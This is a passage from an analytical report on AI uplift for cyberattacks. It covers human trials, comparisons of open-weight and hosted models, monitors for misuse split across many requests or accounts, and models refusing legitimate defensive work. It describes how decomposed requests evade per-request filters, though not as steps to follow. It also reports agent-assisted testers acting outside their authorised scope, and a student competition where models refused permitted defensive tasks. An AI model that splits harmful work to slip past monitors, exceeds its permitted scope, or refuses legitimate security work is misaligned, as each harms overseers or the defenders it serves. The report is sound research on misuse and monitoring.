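Almost nobody finished the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. However, the differences in speed and most of the estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

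A trial can fail to find a statistically significant difference even if AI helped. Suppose 12 of 40 novices finish without AI and 19 of 40 finish with it. The difference is about 18 percentage points, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly -4 to 39 points, so the result is compatible with no help at all and with help that more than doubles the completion rate. Completion rates on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because a model can help people a great deal without getting any of them to the end.

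The speed figures also cover only participants who finished. If AI helped weaker participants finish, the finishers in the AI group would be less skilled on average than those in the other group, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

AI helped the novices most on the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some of the basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. This fits the point about beginners and their first tool, and it suggests that explanations may matter most because they keep people trying who would otherwise have given up. The researchers recommend that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a small improvement could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

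The participants used ordinary models with their safeguards on. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of that group needed at least three further messages. The refusals slowed them down. The trial therefore measured what a member of the public could get from these models in 2025, which was probably less than the models could have provided.

#### A trial with a coding agent

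*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found a much larger effect. The trial matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other could not use any language model. Each had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network, and experts scored the weaknesses they demonstrated.

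People with the model scored 65.95 points on average, compared with 26.75 for those without it, and outscored their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. A result this one-sided would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001). But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the best score with AI was 135.

The results also resemble the five-step example. All 40 participants got into the part of the network that faced the public internet. Getting from there into the internal network was harder. Thirteen of the 20 people with AI managed it, compared with three of the 20 without. Among those who got in, the two groups demonstrated weaknesses on about the same number of machines, averaging 7.77 with AI and 8.00 without. The three who got in unaided were probably unusually skilled, so the similar averages don't show that AI is useless inside a network. But the results do suggest that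 most of the difference between the groups came from getting into the internal network.

With only 20 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. The rates of internal access were 65% and 15%, a difference of 50 points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 76 points if the groups are treated as independent. Even a 24-point difference would be substantial.

Yu and colleagues also had the agent attack the network on its own. It scored 76, more than the average person with or without AI, but never got into the internal network. The people who did get in contributed something this model lacked. A drawback of using AI was that 15 of the 20 people with it took actions outside the part of the network they had permission to test, compared with two of those without it. This is a serious fault in a penetration test, but it would matter to a criminal only if the extra activity drew attention.

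#### What the trials leave open

The other evidence is weaker. At NeuroGrid, a three-day hacking contest, 120 teams using AI agents completed challenges at a significantly higher rate than 958 human teams, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may simply have been more serious competitors. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared only one novice, who had an AI tool, with 29 contestants from the previous year, so it can show that a result is possible but not how common it is.

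AI guidance also helps defenders. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), people with little experience of network data became significantly better at detecting intrusions when they worked with a model. A trial that covers only attackers cannot show whether attacks would succeed more often if both sides had the same help.

None of these trials measured the effect of explanations separately from other kinds of help. RAND's participants could ask a chatbot for anything it would give them, and the people in Yu's trial had a tool that ran commands for them. The results are consistent with guidance adding a little and execution adding a lot, but the two trials used different models, tasks and participants, any of which could explain the difference in results.

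A better trial would randomly assign people to a model that only explains, a model that also writes code, or an agent that runs the code, and compare them with a group that has only a search engine. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) applies some of this design to defensive tasks. Each participant repairs two vulnerable programs with a model and two without, with web access throughout, and hidden tests catch repairs that only appear to work. No one has run such a trial for attack tasks, so there is no good experimental estimate of how much explanations alone add.

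### How quickly the results go out of date

Only a few months later, RAND's researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person had little to do except deal with programs that had stopped responding.

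Participants in the original trial had up to eight hours and access to the best chatbots of August 2025, but almost none completed the harder challenges. They could get explanations but often couldn't turn them into a working attack. Someone with an agent doesn't have to understand the explanation. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do tasks that technically skilled people couldn't do in 2025.

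This test of agents had no control group, so it doesn't measure uplift the way the original trial did. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, which saved time and money. And the challenges had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. The researchers think tests with active defenders are now necessary, because models have nearly exhausted what simpler tests can measure.

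Even so, the gap between a team of struggling novices and a cost of $20 is too wide for these caveats to explain. It also undermines the usual way of interpreting a human trial. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate that the length of the security tasks models can complete had been doubling about every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, models released nine months after those in RAND's trial would handle tasks almost four times as long. Recruiting participants, running a trial and publishing the results can easily take nine months.

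The comparison group is also changing. Yu and colleagues surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience, and 95% had used a language model for that work in the past year. Of those, 54% relied mainly on general coding agents and only 9% on chatbots. A trial comparing people with and without AI still measures what AI adds in total, but for someone who already uses a model every day, the practical question is how much the next model improves on it.

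### Open-weight models as the baseline

If a developer restricts a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls, an attacker who has already downloaded an open-weight model loses only the help that the downloaded model can't provide. The downloaded model can replace the hosted one only if it answers the attacker's requests and its answers are useful, and tests often measure only one of these.

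Scale AI's comparison mostly measures how willing models are to help with cyber misuse. In September 2026, the company gave six models 1,849 prompts asking for such help. Another model judged the answers and recorded a violation if an answer was clearly offensive and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

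Oathout and colleagues conclude that refusing a developer who asks how a port scanner works protects nobody, because an attacker will turn to a more permissive model. This is surely right for port scanners. For harder work, it depends on how capable the permissive model is, and an answer can be specific enough to act on but fail when someone tries it. The paper's prompts were single messages, so its percentages don't show how the models behave over a long conversation or as agents.

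The safeguards on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 didn't prevent it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated network, but it was less successful at them than the strongest models. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, and its British counterpart AISI assessed it in July, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model. On 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 component, Kimi K3 never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 on average. On a simulated company network where a full takeover requires 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models.

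The American models are capable, but much less likely to help members of the public. CAISI and AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the gap shows how much the restrictions were withholding. In July that was a lot, particularly the ability to turn a known vulnerability into a full exploit.

Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. An attacker who can afford ten attempts may not care about the average.

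#### How far behind the open-weight models are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how many months open-weight models trail closed ones. The institute paired each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then compared their release dates. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier on short security tasks. On simulated networks, which require a long series of actions, it matched one from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

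Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones vary with the task and the tester. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on one simulated network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and hadn't been the best of its time. CAISI estimated that the same model was about eight months behind across all the abilities it tested, not just security. AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

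GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are also cheaper to run than Claude Opus. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the cost of one with Opus.

Open-weight models have stayed roughly the same number of months behind since July, but they are now far more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that Moonshot's newer model had caught up with Anthropic's restricted June model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so Anthropic's lead over any freely downloadable model lasted about five months on these tests.

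On the easiest of the three networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, as Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. The two models are close, but so few attempts can't show which is better. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 nearly did. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42, and Kimi refused none of the tasks. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-defended company might still stop both models.

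Neither model broke into Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's networks, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both had. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Someone who has the weights can often undo refusal training easily, but restoring a missing skill should be harder because they have to teach it to the model again. AISI's results suggest that the reduction did not stop Kimi K3.1 Pro from attacking whole networks, perhaps because many intrusions depend on stolen passwords and careless configuration rather than new exploits.

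Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) that models developers judge safe individually can enable misuse when combined. A hosted model's uplift is therefore how much more an attacker can do with both it and open-weight models than with open-weight models alone. A developer that tests only its own model could miss this uplift, because the model might contribute just one ordinary-looking answer that the open-weight models couldn't have produced.

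### When restricting hosted models buys time

Restricting a hosted model delays attackers if the model can do something that open-weight models can't. At the end of 2026, such tasks include breaking into a network as difficult as Zero Energy, and probably writing the most difficult exploits. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open-weight models would reach the level of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, between March and June 2027. The gap could shrink suddenly if a company with a stronger model published its weights.

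Restricting explanations of well-known weaknesses does not delay attackers. If a hosted model refuses to explain SQL injection, an attacker can get the explanation from a textbook, a search engine or an open-weight model. Restricting help with single steps usually causes no delay either, unless weaker models still get the step wrong.

Some attackers could use an open-weight model but don't, either because they don't know that one would do as well or because they prefer a familiar product. Refusals slow these people down, as they did for RAND's participants, and some may give up. Novices seem to gain most from AI guidance at the beginning, so if a few give up then, refusals might prevent more attacks than the small delay suggests. But RAND did not measure how many people would have switched models, and switching gets easier as other companies offer the same open-weight models as online services.

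The value of a delay depends on how much defenders repair before it ends. Suppose a restricted model can find a serious flaw in the systems of 1,000 organisations, vetted defenders already have the model, and open-weight models will be able to find the flaw four to seven months from now. If defenders fix the flaw at 150 organisations a month, between 600 and all 1,000 will be safe from it by the time open-weight models can find it. If they fix it at 20 a month, only 80 to 140 will be.

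## Whether misuse spread over many requests can be detected

Restricting a hosted model delays attackers only if the developer can tell which requests to restrict. When attackers split a harmful task across many requests, the developer may need cross-request monitoring, which means evaluating a series of requests or an account's whole activity.

### Why a filter works better on malware

A filter that checks one request at a time can usually recognise a request for ransomware, since very few people have an innocent reason to ask for it. But a request for help with a log parser, or a later one for a script that copies files, gives the filter almost no evidence of misuse. The purpose may become clear only to someone who reads both requests and everything in between. Sometimes even that isn't enough, because the deciding fact is outside the platform. In OpenAI's "gray zone" cases, for example,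 some of the evidence against the users came from outside ChatGPT.

Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 1,000 times as likely as other users to ask for ransomware. One such request raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from 0.1% to about 50%. If attackers are only twice as likely to ask for a certain network script, one request for it raises the chance to 0.2%. Ten different requests of that kind would multiply the odds by 1,024, which also brings the chance to about 50%.

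That multiplication treats each request as separate evidence, which overstates what the requests show together. A network administrator who needs one of these scripts probably needs several of the others, so the tenth request may add almost no evidence to the first nine. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts likewise found that the number of techniques a user sought help with was a poor guide to how much risk the user posed.

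*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder it is for a filter to detect misuse when it is split into harmless-looking requests. Its benchmark, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, contains 50 multiple-choice questions about biology and 15 about cybersecurity. Safety-trained models refuse these questions, weak models usually get them wrong, and strong models that do answer agree on the answers. The researchers gave Llama Guard, a small safety classifier, two kinds of harmful prompts. Some tried to bypass a model's safeguards, and others asked only for harmless-looking parts of a question. Llama Guard had to distinguish each kind from similar prompts based on questions that models answer freely.

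The score was the chance that the classifier would rate a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on the bypass attempts and 0.60 on the harmless-looking parts. After training on examples of each kind from the same source as the test prompts, it scored 0.89 and 0.76, so the parts remained harder to recognise.

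Openly harmful requests are easier to detect than misuse spread over many requests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested several monitors for the AI developer Reflection AI, using 1,000 harmful requests about attack techniques and 750 legitimate security requests. At a strict setting, a monitor that used the Kimi K3 model to read each request caught 57.6% of the harmful requests and flagged only one legitimate request, so a developer could act on its alarms without bothering many innocent people.

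### What each level of monitoring needs

A developer looking for misuse across multiple requests has to decide how much activity to review together. Reviewing more requires more data about more people.

| Level | What the monitor reads together | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The messages, answers and commands in one conversation | The conversation itself, while it is open |
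| Account | All of one user's conversations | Stored conversations, or a running summary of them, under a stable identity |
| Several accounts | Similar activity by different users | A searchable store covering many users, with details that may link their accounts |
| Several companies | Activity at more than one developer | Identifiers or warning signs that the companies agree to exchange |

Conversation-level monitoring is the easiest to add. Alfano and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity at each word or part of a word. In long sessions where a model used tools as well as answering questions, the classifier detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that had Kimi K3 read the text. The researchers had adjusted both to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate set. Running the classifier on an additional processor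 reduced the main model's output by only 0.6% when 64 people used it at once, so computing costs need not prevent a developer from monitoring every conversation.

Account-level monitoring can connect a question on Monday with a script on Thursday, provided the same account made both requests. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a review by the research organisation GovAI, lists monitoring and access control as separate safeguards that developers apply when they deploy a model. For misuse spread over many requests, monitoring depends on access control, because developers can link a user's requests only if they know that the requests come from the same user.

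Monitoring across several accounts starts by looking for similarities between them. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that automatically groups similar conversations. The system found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic, and investigators concluded that the accounts were part of coordinated abuse. Similarity is weaker evidence in security work, because thousands of unconnected administrators may ask a model almost the same questions on the day a serious vulnerability becomes public.

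Even a monitor that covers every request may not be able to tell an authorised penetration test from a break-in, so the developer still needs identity and authorisation checks like those in the access schemes.

### False alarms when attackers are rare

Most people who ask security questions are presumably not attackers, so even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent users. For example, if 1,000,000 accounts ask security questions in a month and 1,000 of them are malicious, a monitor that catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 attackers and 9,990 innocent users. Only about 8% of the flagged accounts would be malicious.

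The table compares that monitor with one that makes a tenth as many false alarms. It assumes that a human reviewer needs an hour to read an account's history and works 150 hours a month.

| | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious accounts flagged | 900 | 900 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are malicious | 8% | 47% |
| Hours of review each month | 10,890 | 1,899 |
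| Full-time reviewers needed | 73 | 13 |

At $80 an hour, reviewing the first monitor's flags would cost about $870,000 a month, or nearly $1,000 per attacker caught. The second monitor would lower that to about $170 per attacker. Catching more attackers would help much less. If the first monitor caught all 1,000, the malicious share of its flags would rise only from 8% to 9%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and they must judge the same ambiguous requests that the monitor misclassified. Suppose they clear 95% of the innocent accounts and recognise 90% of the attackers. Using the first monitor, the developer would suspend 810 attackers and about 500 innocent users, so 38% of the suspensions would be wrong. With the second monitor, only about 6% would be wrong. An AI reviewer could reduce wage costs, but it would have to work from the same records.

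These results depend heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. If 10,000 of the million accounts were malicious, about 48% of the first monitor's flags would be correct, roughly the same share as if it raised a tenth as many false alarms. A developer planning its review team without this number could start by reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts.

A filter's false-alarm rate can be much higher per account than per request. If a filter wrongly flags one request in 1,000 and its errors are independent, someone who makes 100 legitimate requests a month has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm that month. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on the same people, those whose daily work resembles an attack.

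Reflection AI's tests support that guess. At its looser setting, the company's classifier flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions but 5.73% of 750 legitimate security requests, even though a coding session gives a monitor many more chances to raise an alarm than a single request does. The security requests came from a test of whether models wrongly refuse legitimate work, so they may look more suspicious than a typical defender's questions. Still, a developer that measures false alarms only on ordinary programmers will probably underestimate how often it flags security professionals.

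Instead of suspending a flagged account, the developer could ask the user to verify their identity, or widen the safety margin for that account until someone has reviewed it. The 9,990 innocent users would then lose some time or some help rather than their accounts. This makes frequent false alarms more tolerable, but gives an attacker more time than a suspension would.

### Following one user over time

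Brown and colleagues used Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses to test an account-level monitor. A classifier scores up to 400 of a user's prompts, and a language model then judges up to 30 of the most suspicious ones together. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge, the detection score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. More history helped mainly when the judging model could work out how the prompts were related.

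Most of the account-level monitor's flags were still wrong. When the researchers set it to catch 90% of the harmful cases, between 13% and 19% of its flags were correct, depending on how rare harmful prompts were in a user's history. The filter that judged prompts separately did much worse, with only 1.5% of its flags correct when one prompt in 100 was harmful. But if a developer automatically suspended every user the account-level monitor flagged, at least four in five suspensions would be mistaken.

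Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses also measures uplift, meaning how much the answers to harmless-looking questions help a weak model with a question that a strong one would refuse. In biology, these answers raised the weak model's results by nearly 50%. The gain in cybersecurity was modest, partly because lenient refusal policies in 2025 made models much more willing to answer the cybersecurity questions directly, so asking about the parts of a question added little. The gain could be larger for models that refuse more. Fifteen multiple-choice questions are too few to show how much this kind of help matters in a real attack.

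*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, August 2026) describes a system that keeps an inventory of what each user has obtained from an AI system across sessions. Experts first list the components that someone would need for each known type of harm. After every session, a language model checks which of those components the AI system actually supplied, and Magnet adds them to the user's inventory and never removes them. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for one type of harm.

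This approach ignores users' stated intentions and gives reviewers a specific reason for each flag, such as "four of the six components". But a web developer or system administrator may collect several of the same components over months of ordinary work. Because components are never removed from the inventory, long-standing customers are more likely to reach the threshold than new ones.

Isak and Dressman compared three monitors on 336 sets of conversations, balanced between harmful and harmless. A monitor that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that selected the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%, and the third, Magnet, caught 75.0%. Looking across sessions therefore caught many more attacks, but Magnet did only slightly better than the simpler cross-session method.

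About 95% of Magnet's flags were correct, but only because attacks were so common in the test. If half of the 336 sets were attacks, Magnet wrongly flagged about six of the 168 harmless ones, a rate of 3.6%. At that rate, the illustrative million accounts would produce nearly 36,000 false alarms and 750 correct flags, so only about 2% of the flags would be correct. The 3.6% rate is imprecise because it is based on only about six false alarms. Some of the sets counted as harmless were failed attempts to obtain harmful material, which a developer might well want to know about.

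The test covered only two types of harm, one of them involving computers, and assumed that each attacker used a single user ID. Magnet can detect only the types of harm on its list, so an attack that no expert has broken down into components would go unnoticed until someone added it.

### Stepping in at the right time

A monitor that detects an attack after the intruder has taken the data can help investigators but can't get the data back. A monitor that acts on the first ordinary question interrupts someone who has done nothing wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) presents a test that measures timing as well as accuracy.

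The benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some show decomposed misuse, and others show prompt injection, in which harmful instructions reach the agent through a web page, email or other outside text rather than from its user. Each harmful transcript has a marked "harm window", which starts when the agent first commits to a harmful action and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A monitor gets credit for good timing only if its first alarm falls inside the window.

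The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations and, for the main results, allowed each to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. On decomposed misuse, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the attacks. A monitor that read the whole conversation caught 96%, but its first alarm fell inside the timing window in only 17% of attacks. A similar monitor, told to judge what the agent was doing instead of everything in the conversation, raised its first alarm inside the window in 43% of attacks, with almost no loss in detection. The best configuration for timing did so in 50%.

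Most badly timed alarms came too early. Pramod and colleagues read a sample of these alarms and found that many concerned preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm also stops the attack, but if a legitimate user might take the same step, a developer has little basis for accusing the person at that point. An early alarm could still be useful if it led only to closer monitoring.

The monitors also often flagged transcripts in which the agent refused. For most of the models tested, even monitors that focused on the agent's actions flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts in which the agent refused as soon as harm became possible. Whether these flags count as mistakes depends on what the monitor is for. There was nothing to block, but a developer investigating an account might want to know that its user had made a harmful request.

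### Linking activity across accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with the earlier *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, describes a monitor that looks across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each new request, and software then groups it with similar requests from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the related requests together and judges whether they belong to one attack. Only about 1% of requests wait noticeably longer, because this last step is rare.

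The researchers hid simulated attacks among harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the cross-account monitor caught 81% to 87% of the attacks while flagging 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% at about the same false alarm rate. When the ratio was 100 to one and both monitors flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations, the cross-account monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and the ordinary one caught 55%.

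The cross-account monitor still had an advantage when there were more harmless conversations, but it caught fewer attacks. A real service might have 1,000 or far more harmless conversations for each harmful one, a ratio the researchers did not test. The harmless conversations in the test also came from general coding and web-browsing tasks. A security team's conversations would resemble the simulated attacks much more closely, so a service with many such customers should expect more false alarms.

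The table below applies three of these results to the example of a million accounts. It treats rates for conversations and attacks as rates for accounts, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-conversation monitor in the unified benchmark | 96% | up to 10% | about 1% |
| Magnet | 75% | about 3.6% | about 2% |
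| Cross-account monitor, with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one | 66% | 1.5% | about 4% |

At these settings, none of the three could safely be used on its own to suspend accounts, but they could help a developer choose which accounts to investigate. Stricter settings would produce fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

Theory suggests that better engineering will not entirely solve the problem. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* that harmless answers can add up to harmful information, and that any guaranteed limit on this makes a model less useful to legitimate users. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that monitoring becomes much weaker when a service cannot link requests to one user.

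### How far synthetic data can be trusted

Researchers outside the big AI companies rarely have access to records of real attackers, so they use simulated ones. In the unified benchmark, one Gemma model wrote all the agent's messages and invented the results of its actions. In Magnet's test, AI agents played both the attacker and the assistant. GPT-4.1 wrote the biology and cybersecurity questions in Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, and another model broke them into parts.

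A monitor can do well on synthetic transcripts by detecting patterns specific to the model that wrote them. Real intruders make typing errors, abandon ideas, work on unrelated things and return weeks later. Legitimate security work is just as messy. If the synthetic attackers are more orderly than real ones, these tests overestimate how many attacks a monitor would catch. Pramod and colleagues partly addressed this by testing monitors built on several other models, but the same model still wrote all the transcripts.

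The labels for where harm begins are also uncertain. Language models labelled the unified benchmark's transcripts of decomposed misuse, and when a second model independently labelled 40 of them, the two marked the same message only 67.5% of the time. Some of the badly timed alarms may therefore reflect doubtful labels. No monitor can be consistently right where informed readers could reasonably disagree about when harm began.

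Synthetic data are more useful for comparing monitors. If one monitor catches many more attacks than another in the same transcripts, it is probably better at something that matters. The finding that a wider view helps is fairly convincing because Magnet, the cross-account monitor and Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses all support it with different data. Their false-alarm rates are less reliable because false alarms depend on what real customers do. A developer could measure these rates by running a monitor on its own traffic, without acting automatically on the flags, and having people check a random sample of them.

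### The cost to privacy

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In the illustrative example, the developer watches 999,000 innocent accounts to find 1,000 malicious ones. Monitoring individual conversations adds fairly little intrusion, because the developer's computers have to process them anyway. An account-level monitor has to keep records of past activity, and one that looks for patterns over months has to keep them for months.

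As with the retention rules in the access schemes, the developer then holds a record that can harm its customers if it leaks or someone misuses it. Keeping this record may also deter some people from asking questions. For example, a student may not ask how malware works if they know that the company keeps and analyses every question about it.

Storing less text reduces some of these risks. Magnet, for instance, needs to store only which components a user has received, not the conversations themselves. But an inventory that lists components of a phishing attack under someone's name is also sensitive. And if the developer has deleted the conversations, a user whom Magnet wrongly flags can't point to the passage that explains why they wanted the material. A reasonable compromise would be to delete most conversations quickly, keep those that led to a flag until the user has had a chance to respond,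 and let old inventory entries expire. Letting entries expire would probably make Magnet miss some slow attacks.

Developers can't easily analyse the requests of customers whose data they don't keep. The Clio analysis left out trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. This protects those organisations, but the analysis would also miss misuse of a stolen account at one of them. OpenAI's automated checks for such customers are one way to reduce this gap without staff reading the conversations.

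Stronger identity checks would help developers link a user's requests, but Sun and colleagues point out that they also reduce access and privacy. A passport check would give the developer a person's legal name along with everything they had asked about security. For someone who wants to report a flaw anonymously, or who lives under a government that punishes security research, this could be more dangerous than being refused an answer.

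Sharing information between companies would extend the same trade-off to people who never agreed to it. A system for sharing partly exists. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *The AI Security Landscape*, says it has set up a way for developers to share information about threats. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement dates from March 2025 and covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The threats it describes are mainly attempts to gain access to AI models or manipulate them. Comparing one customer's ordinary-looking requests across several companies would go well beyond that.

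Companies can cooperate more readily when they share a commercial interest. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would use the Forum to exchange information about industrial espionage linked to China (FDD, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026). Each company was protecting its own technology, whereas a company that reports a suspicious customer to its competitors mostly protects other people and risks a complaint from the customer if it is wrong.

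The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a less intrusive kind of cooperation. Members have used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts about cybersecurity and biology, and the Forum plans to try sharing information with developers outside its membership. Shared test data can improve every company's monitor without identifying any customers, but it cannot reveal that one person is getting different parts of an attack from different companies.

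That would require companies to exchange something that identifies accounts, such as payment details or network addresses. They should not exchange raw flags. In the illustrative example, a 1% false-alarm rate means that 92% of the people flagged are innocent, and several companies might cut them off at once. Sharing only cases that investigators had confirmed, along with the reason and a way to appeal, would harm far fewer innocent people, though the warnings would arrive later. In a brief on sharing information and reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) calls for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. Those protections should cover the people flagged as well as the companies that share the information.

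## What refusals cost defenders

When an AI developer blocks ambiguous requests in order to stop a few attackers, it also blocks people doing legitimate security work. Researchers have measured how often models refuse such work, but they know much less about how much those refusals harm defenders.

### Refusals at a student competition

In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, student teams defend working computer systems while professionals attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges with language models from the competition, each with one request and one answer. The students had permission to defend these systems, so the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

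The models refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. It also varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (changing settings to make a break-in harder) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests containing security-sensitive words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for neutral requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the neutral requests as equivalent in meaning, but this comparison did not pair each security-worded request with a neutral one. A student who used the word "exploit" may also have been asking for something riskier.

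Judging by the published percentages, only about 120 requests contained one of these words, and those requests account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Most refusals therefore had some other cause. A statistical summary of a request's whole meaning predicted refusals far better than sensitive words and claims of permission did (0.83 against 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing), so a developer could not solve the problem by deleting a few words from a blocklist.

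Models refused students who said they were authorised or mentioned the competition 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for everyone else. When a request also contained a sensitive word, the rate reached 50%, though the percentages imply that this figure is based on only about ten requests. Removing the claims of permission lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves made refusals more likely. However, the only rewritten request shown in the paper also differs from the original in other ways.

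Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission may lead a model to treat the topic as sensitive, or may resemble the lies attackers tell. Distrusting these claims would be reasonable if attackers made them more often than defenders, which is possible because only about one in 20 of these requests included one. But if an honest explanation makes a model more likely to refuse, defenders have a reason not to give one.

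The reported refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with software that searched for phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm, so a helpful answer with a warning could be counted as a refusal. In a check of 200 responses, the software labelled 50% as refusals, while human reviewers labelled 35%. Those 200 responses can't have been typical of the dataset, because the software labelled only 12.2% of the whole dataset as refusals, so the check doesn't show how much to reduce the other figures.

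### Whether current models refuse as much

All three models date from 2024. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its benchmark, 3R-Bench, contains 150 questions from a public security forum. Three experts chose 50 benign questions, 50 ambiguous ones and 50 requests for high-risk help.

The researchers distinguished full help from partial help that left out the operational details. They also distinguished refusals written by the model from blocks by the company's separate safeguards, since a simple refusal rate would combine the two.

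The models gave full help on almost all the benign questions when the researchers asked them directly. The 50 ambiguous questions, each put to all eight models, produced 301 full answers, 76 partial answers, nine refusals and 14 blocks. Ten of the blocks affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not itself refuse any of the 50 questions.

Yang and colleagues then asked questions after earlier exchanges that they had written themselves. The table shows how often the models gave full help.

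| Questions | Earlier conversation | Asked directly | With that conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
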